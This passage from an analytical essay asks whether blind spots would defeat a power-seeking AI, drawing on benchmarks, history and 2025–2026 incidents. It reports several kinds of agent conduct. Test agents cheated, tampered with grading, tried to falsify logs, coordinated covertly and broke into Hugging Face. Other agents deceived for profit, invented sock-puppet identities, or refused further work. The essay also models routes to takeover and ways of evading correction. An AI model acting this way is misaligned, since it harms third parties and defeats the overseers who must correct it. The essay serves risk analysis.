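4. The agent misunderstood the error and went off to solve a problem that didn't exist.

The agent only had to wait, or check the stock again later. Instead, in one run, Sonnet decided that the system had failed, announced that it was closing the business, tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and then refused to do any more work. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived. It had checked for them only once, before the delivery. It threatened legal action, eventually cutting the notice it gave from 30 days to one second. In another run, Sonnet blamed its poor sales on the location and began looking into permits for a new one.

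These failures were all visible, and the agents noticed that something was wrong. Most of them changed tactics, but they had the wrong explanation, so every new tactic addressed the wrong problem. The earlier calculation is therefore too optimistic for cases like these, because it gave each new tactic an independent chance of success.

Recoveries were rare and not very reassuring. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it reread an old email and worked out that it had tried to stock the machine before the goods arrived. It then stocked the machine and made some sales.

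Each agent could see only a limited amount of its recent history, but running out of memory does not seem to explain why the agents stopped selling. Across the models, there was almost no correlation between when memory filled up and when sales stopped. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory had filled up, and agents using GPT-4o mini did worse when they had more memory.

Sonnet often asked the helper what it had done, whereas other models tended to give it a job and not follow up. Checking may have helped, because it can reveal failures the agent would otherwise miss.

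Models from several companies made the delivery mistake, so switching models might not have avoided it. Restarting the same model would have had a reasonable chance of success. Sonnet made money in three of its five runs, which suggests that it tended to misread deliveries but did not always do so.

### Newer vending scores

The successor test includes more of the problems that ruined the early runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, agents now run the business for a simulated year and face adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is how much money the agent has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

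In early 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 from a $500 start, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives a record of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic describes that run as competitive, and Andon Labs has a separate version in which agents compete, so the figure may not be comparable. An agent that fell apart over a late delivery in most of its runs could hardly reach the averages Futurism reported, so something has improved a lot since early 2025, though averages don't show how often the newer agents still collapse.

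Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year, more than five times Opus 5's total. An agent that turns $500 into $11,000 has good reason to think it is doing well. Its accounts don't show the money it could have made, so it has no failure to notice. *AutoVend* (2026) found a similar shortfall in a test where agents manage a network of vending machines and pay for each visit to restock one. Four out of five agents did worse than fixed stock-management rules, which, unlike the agents, can't notice a failure or think of a new tactic.

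This kind of underperformance would slow a misaligned AI but not necessarily stop it, since a business that makes a sixth of its potential earnings still brings in money. The underperformance would matter more if the AI were competing against people who used their own resources well.

Newer models do not always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Opus 4.8 a step back in performance and a step forward in alignment. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had deceived others to make more money, but Opus 4.8 apparently did not. Opus 5 later set the benchmark's record while making up bids from suppliers. A dishonest agent has more tactics to fall back on, so tests of well-behaved models may underestimate how well a misaligned one would recover from failure. But honesty may not be the reason Opus 4.8 did worse. Anthropic's system card reportedly lists poor robustness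 against adversarial agents among its failings in this test, which would support the claim that opponents can exploit an agent's weaknesses.

### Identical attempts with different results

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks. One exercise has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole exercise in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published about a month later, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

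All ten attempts at the exercise started from the same position. Because the early version of Mythos Preview finished three times, none of its failures came from a step it can never complete. If the attempts are independent, it would finish at least once in three tries about 66% of the time, and the newer version, with a 60% success rate, would do so about 94% of the time. These figures are rough because ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%.

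A second exercise gives better evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview had improved. The early version never completed it, while the newer one did in three of ten attempts. This is a small piece of evidence against premise 1, though two exercises can't show whether a different weakness replaced the old one.

AISI also found that models made further progress when given more time, up to the limit it had set. Extra time would not have helped if they had only been repeating failed actions. However, these results count only steps and completions, so they don't show how many mistakes the models made or how many they fixed.

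The networks in these exercises had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. This makes retrying much more attractive than it would be in reality. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of succeeding on its first try, and each failure alerts defenders and halves the chance that the next try succeeds. Its chance would be 15% on the second try and 7.5% on the third, for an overall chance of 45%, compared with 66% if every try had a 30% chance. If defenders removed the model after its first failure, its overall chance would stay at 30%.

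The replies look fairly strong for visible failures, and stronger for the models of 2026 than for those of 2024. Agents mostly stopped repeating what didn't work, and the best ones now complete long tasks that earlier models would have failed. The replies are weaker where an agent sees that a plan has failed but misjudges why, or where the failed attempt does lasting harm to its plans before it can change tactics, for example by leading someone to call the police.

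### Errors that models do not see

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models miss errors that they are able to recognise. It puts the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continues. For instance, when a user claimed that 1 + 1 = 3, a model corrected the claim and explained why it was wrong. When the claim was in the model's own answer, the model stopped there without correcting it.

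If a model corrects the user's mistake but not its own, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui measures the gap like this:

1 − (success rate after its own errors) / (success rate after the user's errors)

The score is the percentage by which a model's success rate falls when the error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reached the right answer after 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own would score 65%. Fourteen openly available models without reasoning training averaged 64.5% on tasks ranging from trivial questions to multi-step maths problems, and the results were similar for logic puzzles and tracking objects. Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat better, at 41.4%.

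Adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the gap by 89.3% on average. With reasoning mode switched off, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model recovered from 4.5% of its own errors. It recovered from 79.3% with "Wait" added and from 89.4% with reasoning switched on.

Tsui thinks the cause is training data. People who write example answers for chatbots usually write polished ones, which rarely include a mistake and its correction. The data for reasoning models are full of such corrections. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from reasoning data, its gap shrank by 76%. Most reasoning models had little or no gap, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's. But a small DeepSeek reasoning model still had a gap of 49% on the easiest questions.

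This weakness is systematic, which makes it a blind spot, but it is not persistent. A modest amount of training removed most of it, and companies largely removed it unintentionally when they trained models to reason. This is one of the clearer cases of a weakness going away as models improved.

The result is less encouraging for errors that models make themselves. Tsui planted the mistakes in the main tests. In a further test, Tsui showed models errors of their own that they had previously missed, presented as if they came from the user, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise many of the others, in which case a reminder to think again would not help. Tsui suggests that passing a model's work to other agents may help, because each would treat the mistakes as someone else's. On these figures, a second copy of the same model would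 have caught few of the errors that the first had missed. A different model, or a person, might catch more.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that asking a model to reconsider can also make it replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and recommends counting these changes as well as the corrections. Every answer in Tsui's main tests contained a mistake, so those tests could not measure how often correct answers are lost. An agent in the world doesn't know which of its beliefs are wrong. If it doubted all of them equally, it would waste a lot of time and abandon some good plans.

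*The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which models that answered without thinking became more error-prone after earlier mistakes. In thinking mode, Qwen3's accuracy at the hundredth turn remained relatively stable. So reasoning seems to help by catching some mistakes and limiting the damage from others. But thinking for longer about the same false information may produce a more elaborate false conclusion.

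### When the failure stays hidden

Skill at recovering from visible failures doesn't help an agent with the failures it overlooks. Most failures become visible eventually, but the agent must detect them early enough to respond, and KataGo didn't detect its failure in time.

Opponents have a strong incentive to delay the moment when the AI notices it is failing. Police who have persuaded one of its accomplices to cooperate would tell the accomplice to keep taking the AI's money and reporting success. A company whose network it has entered might feed it worthless files. None of the tests above includes an opponent who works this hard to make failure look like success. The adversarial suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 come closest, because an agent that accepts an inflated price may never learn that it could have paid less. The tests are therefore much better evidence about whether an AI would notice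 accidental failures than about whether it would notice failures an opponent is hiding.

Besides asking for advice and starting small, an agent can guard against failures it doesn't notice by following several plans at once. This is the best version of the reply about changing tactics, because the agent doesn't need to know which plan has failed. But it works only if the plans don't all depend on the same mistaken belief, and each extra plan involves more people who might reveal it.

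## How much competence gaining power requires

Traps that exploit an AI's blind spots matter only if the AI has to face them. Critics who think average-case competence is enough to gain power expect that the AI mostly won't have to. Whether they are right depends on how the AI tries to gain power and how good its opponents are.

### Trade and open conflict

An AI could accumulate power steadily by earning money, persuading people and taking on responsibilities they give it. Most situations it would face in doing so are ordinary, like supplying customers with the right goods or giving managers sensible advice. Some people will try to cheat the AI, as they would any business, but few will spend a year working out how to make it fail. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned AI could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

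In an open contest, opponents choose many of the situations the AI faces. They can look for the ones it handles worst and create them repeatedly, as the adversary did to KataGo.

In the probability model, the agent that met a trigger in one situation in a thousand, and recovered from nine in ten, had a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 situations. That chance falls to 55% if the last 100 situations are a contest in which one in twenty is a trap, but only to 82% if the contest is limited to the final 20. An AI that gains most of what it needs peacefully may have to survive only a short contest.

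People might give it a lot of help before then. Carlsmith imagines that humans have bred very intelligent chimpanzees, which can design vaccines or win elections for whoever uses them. Even if everyone knew the chimps might seize power given the chance, some people would use them anyway, and those who refused would lose their elections and fall behind their competitors. The chimps would gain influence by being useful, and they could be useful even if they were easy to fool.

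Peaceful trade can also turn into conquest. The English East India Company had traded in India for about a century and a half when it won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, with the help of a Bengali commander it had persuaded to change sides. Within a decade it was collecting Bengal's taxes.

One AI wouldn't have to do all this alone. No single person rules the world, as Carlsmith points out, but chimpanzees still have no say in how it is run. Many misaligned AIs, each with a modest share of the economy, could leave people in a similar position. If one failed because of a blind spot, the others could carry on, unless they had the same blind spot.

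### Earning authority

The steady route may be much slower than an AI's abilities suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that capability does not turn directly into power. They distinguish new AI methods from the applications companies make with them, and both from adoption, when people and organisations change what they do. In Narayanan's slides of the same name, the method is a language model and the application is an AI code editor. Individuals first use the editor to make simple apps, and bigger changes come later.

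Narayanan and Kapoor think that in areas where mistakes can cause serious harm, AI adoption lags decades behind what the methods can do. Good exam results do little to shorten this lag, because they poorly predict how useful a system will be at work.

This delay gives people time to find blind spots. A hospital that has an AI write appointment letters before letting it handle prescriptions may discover some strange failures while they do little harm. So a blind spot could hinder even a power-seeking AI with no enemies, because nobody would give it more responsibility.

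But a trial period mostly measures average-case competence. KataGo's users apparently went three years without exploiting its trouble with loops of stones. An AI whose blind spots come up rarely enough would also pass the hospital's trial.

An AI could also avoid the wait by stealing money or breaking into computers. A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), distinguishes misuse from effects on the labour market. The argument that AI will change the labour market slowly rests on how long companies take to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation, while the argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. A power-seeking AI that steals is more like a criminal than a new employee, so slow adoption would give much less protection against it.

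*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that adoption is slow and that reliability lags behind capability, but disputes that this makes AI a normal technology, because AI might still change human life more than anything before it. Slow adoption would also do little to stop an AI that was willing to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities, so their argument does not rule out faster routes.

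### When an early failure gives the AI away

Carlsmith treats the step from serious harm to lost control as a separate premise. In his earlier premises, misaligned AIs seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. His argument also requires this power-seeking to grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. In 2021 he gave that a 40% chance, assuming the earlier premises were true.

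The main reason for doubt is that people may notice and stop the AI, which he calls correction. Correction can be easy, as when a lab shuts down a system after seeing that it tried to open a Bitcoin wallet. It is much harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

Blind spots could make misaligned AIs easier to correct, because a weak AI that forgets about a log file or confides in the wrong person exposes itself before it can do much harm. People might then recall products, pass laws or sign international agreements. Accidents at nuclear power plants, for example, helped persuade countries such as the United States to build fewer plants. This seems like one of the more plausible ways blind spots could protect people, and it works even if later systems no longer have them.

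However, Carlsmith doubts that early warnings would be enough. People may fix the behaviour they saw without fixing the goal behind it. For example, if developers penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't catch. Some actors might also continue despite the warnings because they want the profits or fear their rivals. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, but more than 30 years later the problem was still getting worse.

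A more capable AI can better predict which attempts to gain power would fail. The failed attempts that warn people may therefore stop even if the AIs' goals are as bad as before, and people may conclude that they have solved the problem. An AI may need much the same understanding to see the benefits of power as to see the risk of getting caught. If so, the period of clumsy attempts could be short.

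This last argument is weaker if AIs have persistent blind spots about what people will detect. Such an AI could be very capable at most things and still get caught. But its developers would learn from the failure, and they might find it easier to fix the blind spots than the misaligned goal. The next attempt to gain power would then be more competent.

### The defenders' blind spots

An AI with blind spots can still win a contest if it does better than its opponents, who have blind spots of their own. Carlsmith makes the related point that success depends on both a system's capability and the opposition it faces.

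Suppose that in any month there is a probability *a* that the AI's blind spots defeat it for good, and a probability *d* that the defenders' blind spots let it win. If both are small, the AI's chance of eventually winning is approximately

*d* / (*a* + *d*)

With *a* at 2% and *d* at 1%, the AI wins about a third of the time. If both sides become ten times as robust, the contest takes about ten times as long, but the AI's chance of winning barely changes. You therefore can't infer much about who will win from the fact that an AI has a fatal blind spot unless you also know how robust the defenders are.

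The contest may also favor the AIs, because people who defeat one AI can face another, but they cannot recover from losing power permanently. If five such AIs tried in turn, each with an independent one-in-three chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is 87%. If people learned enough from each attempt to halve the next AI's chance, that probability would fall to 52%, so even imperfect correction helps a great deal.

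Exploitable defenders could be a problem even before the AI leaves the lab. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a developer who trains a powerful model using an overseer, a second AI that scores the model's behaviour in place of a human judge. Training pushes the model towards whatever gets a high score, including behaviour that only fools the overseer. Overseers for language models have given high scores to gibberish. Human judges can be fooled too. One system learned during training to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

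The company may also use other AI systems to check the finished model. If the model fails one check, the company will probably adjust the training and try again rather than discard a very expensive model. This gives the model another chance to get past the checks.

Hostile governments or misaligned AIs might trick even a well-meaning AI, once it is released, into working against the people it should protect. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests that if nobody ever finds a reliable defence, rivals might deter one another by threatening to retaliate, as nuclear powers do. But it is often hard to tell who is behind a cyberattack, and launching one takes few resources. Deterrence might work even less well on an AI that has escaped because, as Carlsmith notes, there may be no obvious target for retaliation.

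Defenders have advantages too. Carlsmith expects the world to be better at detecting and resisting dangerous AI by the time it needs to be, partly because people will have AI systems helping them. He also points out that an AI that outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best organisations with the best available technology. People in a large organisation can check one another's judgement, and they may not all miss the same thing, though this helps less if they all rely on the same AI model.

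### Three conquests

Some people who worry about an AI takeover point to three Spanish and Portuguese conquerors. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he had taken the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200, captured the Inca emperor in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque took several important ports around the Indian Ocean. They had better weapons than many of their enemies but no godlike powers, and they knew fairly little about the societies they attacked.

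They also made serious mistakes. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men, but he survived, gathered local allies and came back.

The Inca emperor Atahualpa made a mistake he could not recover from. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, he had about 40,000 soldiers nearby and felt he had little to fear. The Spaniards ambushed him, collected an enormous ransom in gold and executed him anyway. Later Inca forces got used to fighting men on horseback and won some battles, but by then they had lost much of their strength.

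If a small group with poor local knowledge can gain power, an AI might be able to do so without overwhelming power or perfect judgement, as long as it is somewhat better at strategy and diplomacy than the people it faces.

The main objection is that the Inca empire was already falling apart from disease when Pizarro defeated it. Smallpox reached the Incas before he did and killed an emperor and his heir, which led to a civil war. By some estimates, the disease killed between 60% and 90% of the population within a few years.

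Defenders of the argument reply that the Incas would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards after losing nine tenths of their people, and that disease did not help Afonso. The critics answer that a country that loses that many people also loses its commanders and its ability to organise, so its strength falls by far more than nine tenths. They also say that Afonso captured mostly ports, not civilisations.

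The critics seem right that the conquests can't show what a small advantage in cunning achieves by itself, because horses, steel, ships, disease and local allies also contributed. But this objection does little to weaken the point about relative robustness. The conquerors succeeded despite their ignorance because their opponents had bigger problems. An AI could benefit in the same way from a war or a pandemic that it did not cause.

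These cases are also a biased sample, since people remember conquerors who succeeded. The argument's defenders answer that three such men from one corner of Europe, within about thirty years, are unlikely to have all been lucky. That is some evidence of a shared advantage, but much weaker evidence about how often small groups with blind spots succeed in general.

### Germany's trust in Enigma

The German armed forces used a machine called Enigma to encipher their radio messages during the Second World War. Ratcliff writes in *Delusions of Intelligence* that its maker advertised more than 15 trillion possible substitutions for each letter typed. The Allies still read many of the messages, including orders to German submarines.

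German commanders had several warnings. The examples below come from *Misplaced trust in signal security* (Times Higher Education's 2007 review of Ratcliff's book), the Naval Submarine League, and *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* (a history by US Navy codebreakers).

| Date | Warning | German response |
|---|---|---|
| May 1941 | The British find and sink the battleship *Bismarck* | Blame loose talk and secret agents |
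| September 1941 | Convoys begin to avoid the U-boats | Rule out a broken cipher, but add precautions and investigate |
| August 1943 | An agent reports that the Americans are reading U-boat messages | Call this very improbable, but check again |
| March 1944 | A second supply ship sinks in remote waters within about a month | Introduce emergency cipher settings and investigate |

After the sinking in March 1944, a U-boat captain reported that someone had presumably been betraying the supply meetings systematically. Within 48 hours, headquarters was sending out new settings based on the names of particular crew members, so that only certain commanders could read the messages. This was a good defence against spies, prisoners who talked and stolen documents, but *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher* explains that it did little against codebreakers. An investigation into the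 losses apparently concluded that the Allies could have found the ships by tracing their radio signals and analysing traffic patterns.

This looks like a persistent blind spot. The Germans noticed their losses, investigated them and changed tactics, but they kept settling on the wrong explanation. The vending agents similarly blamed suppliers or the location for a late delivery.

The wrong explanations lasted partly because they were plausible. Allied radar had improved, and the British had captured a machine and cipher documents in 1941. The evidence was also mixed. Between September 1943 and March 1944, U-boats reported Allied forces at 21 of 48 major meetings at sea, so more than half passed without such a report. The Germans also disagreed among themselves about how safe Enigma was, and historians have not studied all the records of the German investigations in detail.

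Meanwhile, after each attack that relied directly on deciphered messages, the Americans searched German radio traffic for signs that the Germans suspected their messages were being read. An AI's opponents could do the same if they could read its messages.

Late in the war, the Germans came close to fixing the problem by accident. They gave individual U-boats their own ciphers, apparently because they still feared that the Allies would capture one. Breaking each of these ciphers was as hard as breaking a new month of ordinary Enigma traffic, and the Allies broke only two, in April 1945. But the change came too late, and it was incomplete because the Germans also kept using the ordinary cipher. Even so, an agent that misunderstands why it is failing may recover if its precautions are broad enough.

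The Allies had blind spots too. Times Higher Education reports that, between 1940 and 1943, deciphered messages gave the Germans the positions of up to 60% of North Atlantic convoys. But the Allies set up teams to attack their own ciphers and look for mistakes. *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, another chapter of the US Navy history, says they feared in February 1943 that one convoy cipher was compromised, had proof in May, and then took action. By September they feared for another cipher, which had also been compromised. The Germans didn't accept that the Allies had broken Enigma until the British government announced it in 1974.

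Germany's misplaced trust in Enigma did not stop it from conquering most of Europe by 1941. The Allies also could not win just by reading German messages. They did not have enough ships and aircraft in the Atlantic for a general offensive against the U-boats until May 1943, after which they steadily used the messages to find and sink them. Even a very useful blind spot may not help defenders who are too weak to exploit it.

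Enigma is also famous because the blind spot was so damaging and the secret eventually came out. We know much less about power-seekers whose blind spots nobody found, or about small expeditions that failed in their first month. Enigma and the conquests show that blind spots can matter a lot or surprisingly little, but we can't tell which is more common from two cases chosen for being striking. Nor can we tell from them how an AI would fare, since it could copy itself, and people could copy and study it. A fairer historical test would take every serious attempt to seize power in some region over a century and count how many failed because of a mistake the power-seeker kept making.

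## Agents facing real people and organisations in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, AI agents have dealt with real customers, security teams and volunteers, who do things the designers of simulated tests didn't plan for. Public reports describe four cases in enough detail to show what the agents got wrong, who noticed, and whether the agents recovered.

### A shopkeeper that could be talked into anything

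In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and took requests from staff. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the first phase Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a big loss.

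For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. New instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the changes that helped most. Fairly routine measures therefore fixed much of what Claudius got wrong in ordinary trade.

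These measures did less to protect Claudius from customers who set out to trick it. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it handing out discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots.

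When an engineer proposed agreeing in advance on the price of a large January delivery of onions, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, but backed down when someone corrected it. But when Claudius announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, based on votes it had never seen, the people running the experiment had to take back control.

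By then, Anthropic's staff were getting bored with tricking the agent, so Anthropic lent it to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* summarises the three-week trial. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 at a time. Reporters persuaded it to cut its prices to zero and give away its stock. It then began refusing such requests, until a reporter produced forged board minutes suspending Cash's authority and the pursuit of profit, and the goods were free again. Toohey (2025), in *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, reports that the business ended more than $1,000 in the red.

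Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because training Claude to be helpful made it behave like a friend who wants to be nice. A misaligned AI might not care about being nice. However, believing a forged document is a factual mistake that an AI with very different goals could also make. Claudius also had help from people at Anthropic's office, who knew what it was trying to do and wanted it to succeed. An AI with a secret plan would have fewer people to correct it.

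### Spies who checked the model's work

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity, which it disclosed two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude's coding tool to try to break into about 30 organisations worldwide. Anthropic claimed that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, though PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that some security specialists were sceptical.

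Claude's most obvious weakness was that it invented some findings and overstated others, so the attackers had to check its work. Some of the intrusions still succeeded. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes one expert who found these details believable, including the fact that only a minority of the targets were compromised. Another, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa, called the campaign "a hybrid model", with AI coordinating the work under human direction.

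An agent working alone could seriously undermine its own plans by inventing findings. It might, for example, base a week of plans on a password that it wrongly believed worked. In this campaign, the people in charge could discard the false findings and keep the true ones, so they did most of the work of recovering from the agent's errors. The campaign also didn't need a high success rate. If each of 30 independent attempts had a one-in-ten chance of success, at least one would succeed about 96% of the time.

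Anthropic could see the attackers' activity because they were using its service. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned their accounts and notified the affected organisations. No model provider would have been watching attackers who ran a model on their own computers, or an AI that had escaped.

### A cheat that would have worked

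In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. By accident, an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through that weakness.

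*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they fetched software from a shared internal store, and some of them worked out how to leave messages there for others. About 1,200 agents used this message board to swap discoveries, hand out jobs and set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

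Within hours of setting up the board, the agents found a way to work out any task's hidden data without using the intended weakness. They could have submitted this data and received full marks. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read the record of their actions and disqualify anyone who had cheated, a check that OpenAI had never set up.

Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to defeat it. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, some to falsify the records, and others to tamper with the grading. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grading worked. Having several plans didn't help, because every plan depended on the same false belief.

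The agents had trouble discovering the mistake because a run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so it never saw its score. They understood this problem, and a few left behind programs that would send information about the grading to the board after their runs ended, at some risk of ruining their own tasks. Some signals reached the board, but the agents continued to hold the false belief.

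The agents made cruder mistakes too. Several crashed their own runs while experimenting. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing, and went ahead. The agents that wanted to falsify the record of their actions showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, where they discussed the cheating openly. When Hugging Face locked them out, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait. Another correctly concluded that its password no longer worked and told the board.

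These mistakes did not prevent serious damage. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrative access in several parts of the network. But by 13 July they had found no general way past the imaginary check. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running, and the investigators could not establish why.

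### How the agents were found out

Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. The company closed the weaknesses, revoked the stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Much of the intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

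OpenAI, which was running the agents, took longer to understand what they were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. The dates below are from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | Agents are still leaving each other messages a month later |
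| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents probing the internal network | Responders trace this to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents overload the software store, and responders find that someone has gained administrator control of it | OpenAI replaces the store, closes the weakness and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual activity linked to ExploitGym | OpenAI stops the test and links its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

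OpenAI discovered the link between its agents and the attack almost by accident. It contacted Hugging Face about passwords that the agents had collected, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords because of the attack.

In early July, OpenAI wiped the message board and closed the route agents had used to gain control of the store, which makes the following weeks a useful test of recovery. The next agents started on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours some of them were communicating through the new store by a different method. They had some help, because the research model had trained while the earlier board existed. On 19 July, agents using yet another model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. So the agents coped well when they could see that a route was closed, but badly with a false belief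 they couldn't see.

The defenders' AI systems also had weaknesses. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out and blocked the work, so it had to switch to an openly available model. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, some of which came from agents running on the same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive, yet a second reviewing agent flagged the summary as possibly too harsh.

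Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, could not read most of the material themselves, and let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. These constraints limit how much confidence the investigation deserves. They disclose all three, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

### A maintainer who rejected the code

Less than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended, the UK government's AISI had its own incident. Willison (2026) quotes its technical report, which covers 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations on the internet, across 10 of the attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

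*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how AI agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. They invented online identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, the person responsible for approving changes, who rejected the code anyway. As far as the AI Security Institute knows, the agents did no real harm.

Inventing people to support a request shows some understanding of how open-source projects work, and a misaligned AI could use the same tactic. The rejection alone doesn't reveal a blind spot, since a competent human attacker could have failed in the same way. It would take many more attempts, with different maintainers, to find out whether the agents were making a systematic mistake about people.

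AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Cyber Daily reports that AISI began investigating within an hour. AISI then ended the tests. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the models' safeguards. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. These conditions make the incident a weaker guide to how the same models behave in ordinary use, though an AI trying to gain power would be unlikely to wait for permission.

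### Harm without success

The Hugging Face attack suggests that premise 3 (running into blind spots defeats an AI's attempt to gain power) could be true and still not be very reassuring. A false belief kept the agents from getting the score they wanted, but it also gave them their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. If they had known nobody was checking their records, many could have submitted the answer and stopped. An AI whose misunderstanding dooms its bid for power may likewise do a great deal of damage before it fails.

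People stopped the agents, or at least limited the damage, in all four cases, but they usually had an advantage. Anthropic ran the model that the spies were using, and AISI controlled the computers that its agents were running on. An escaped AI could avoid that kind of supervision. The Hugging Face case is more encouraging, because the company detected the agents on its own network without access to them or their records. Any organisation that an AI breaks into has at least this chance of detecting it, if it monitors its network.

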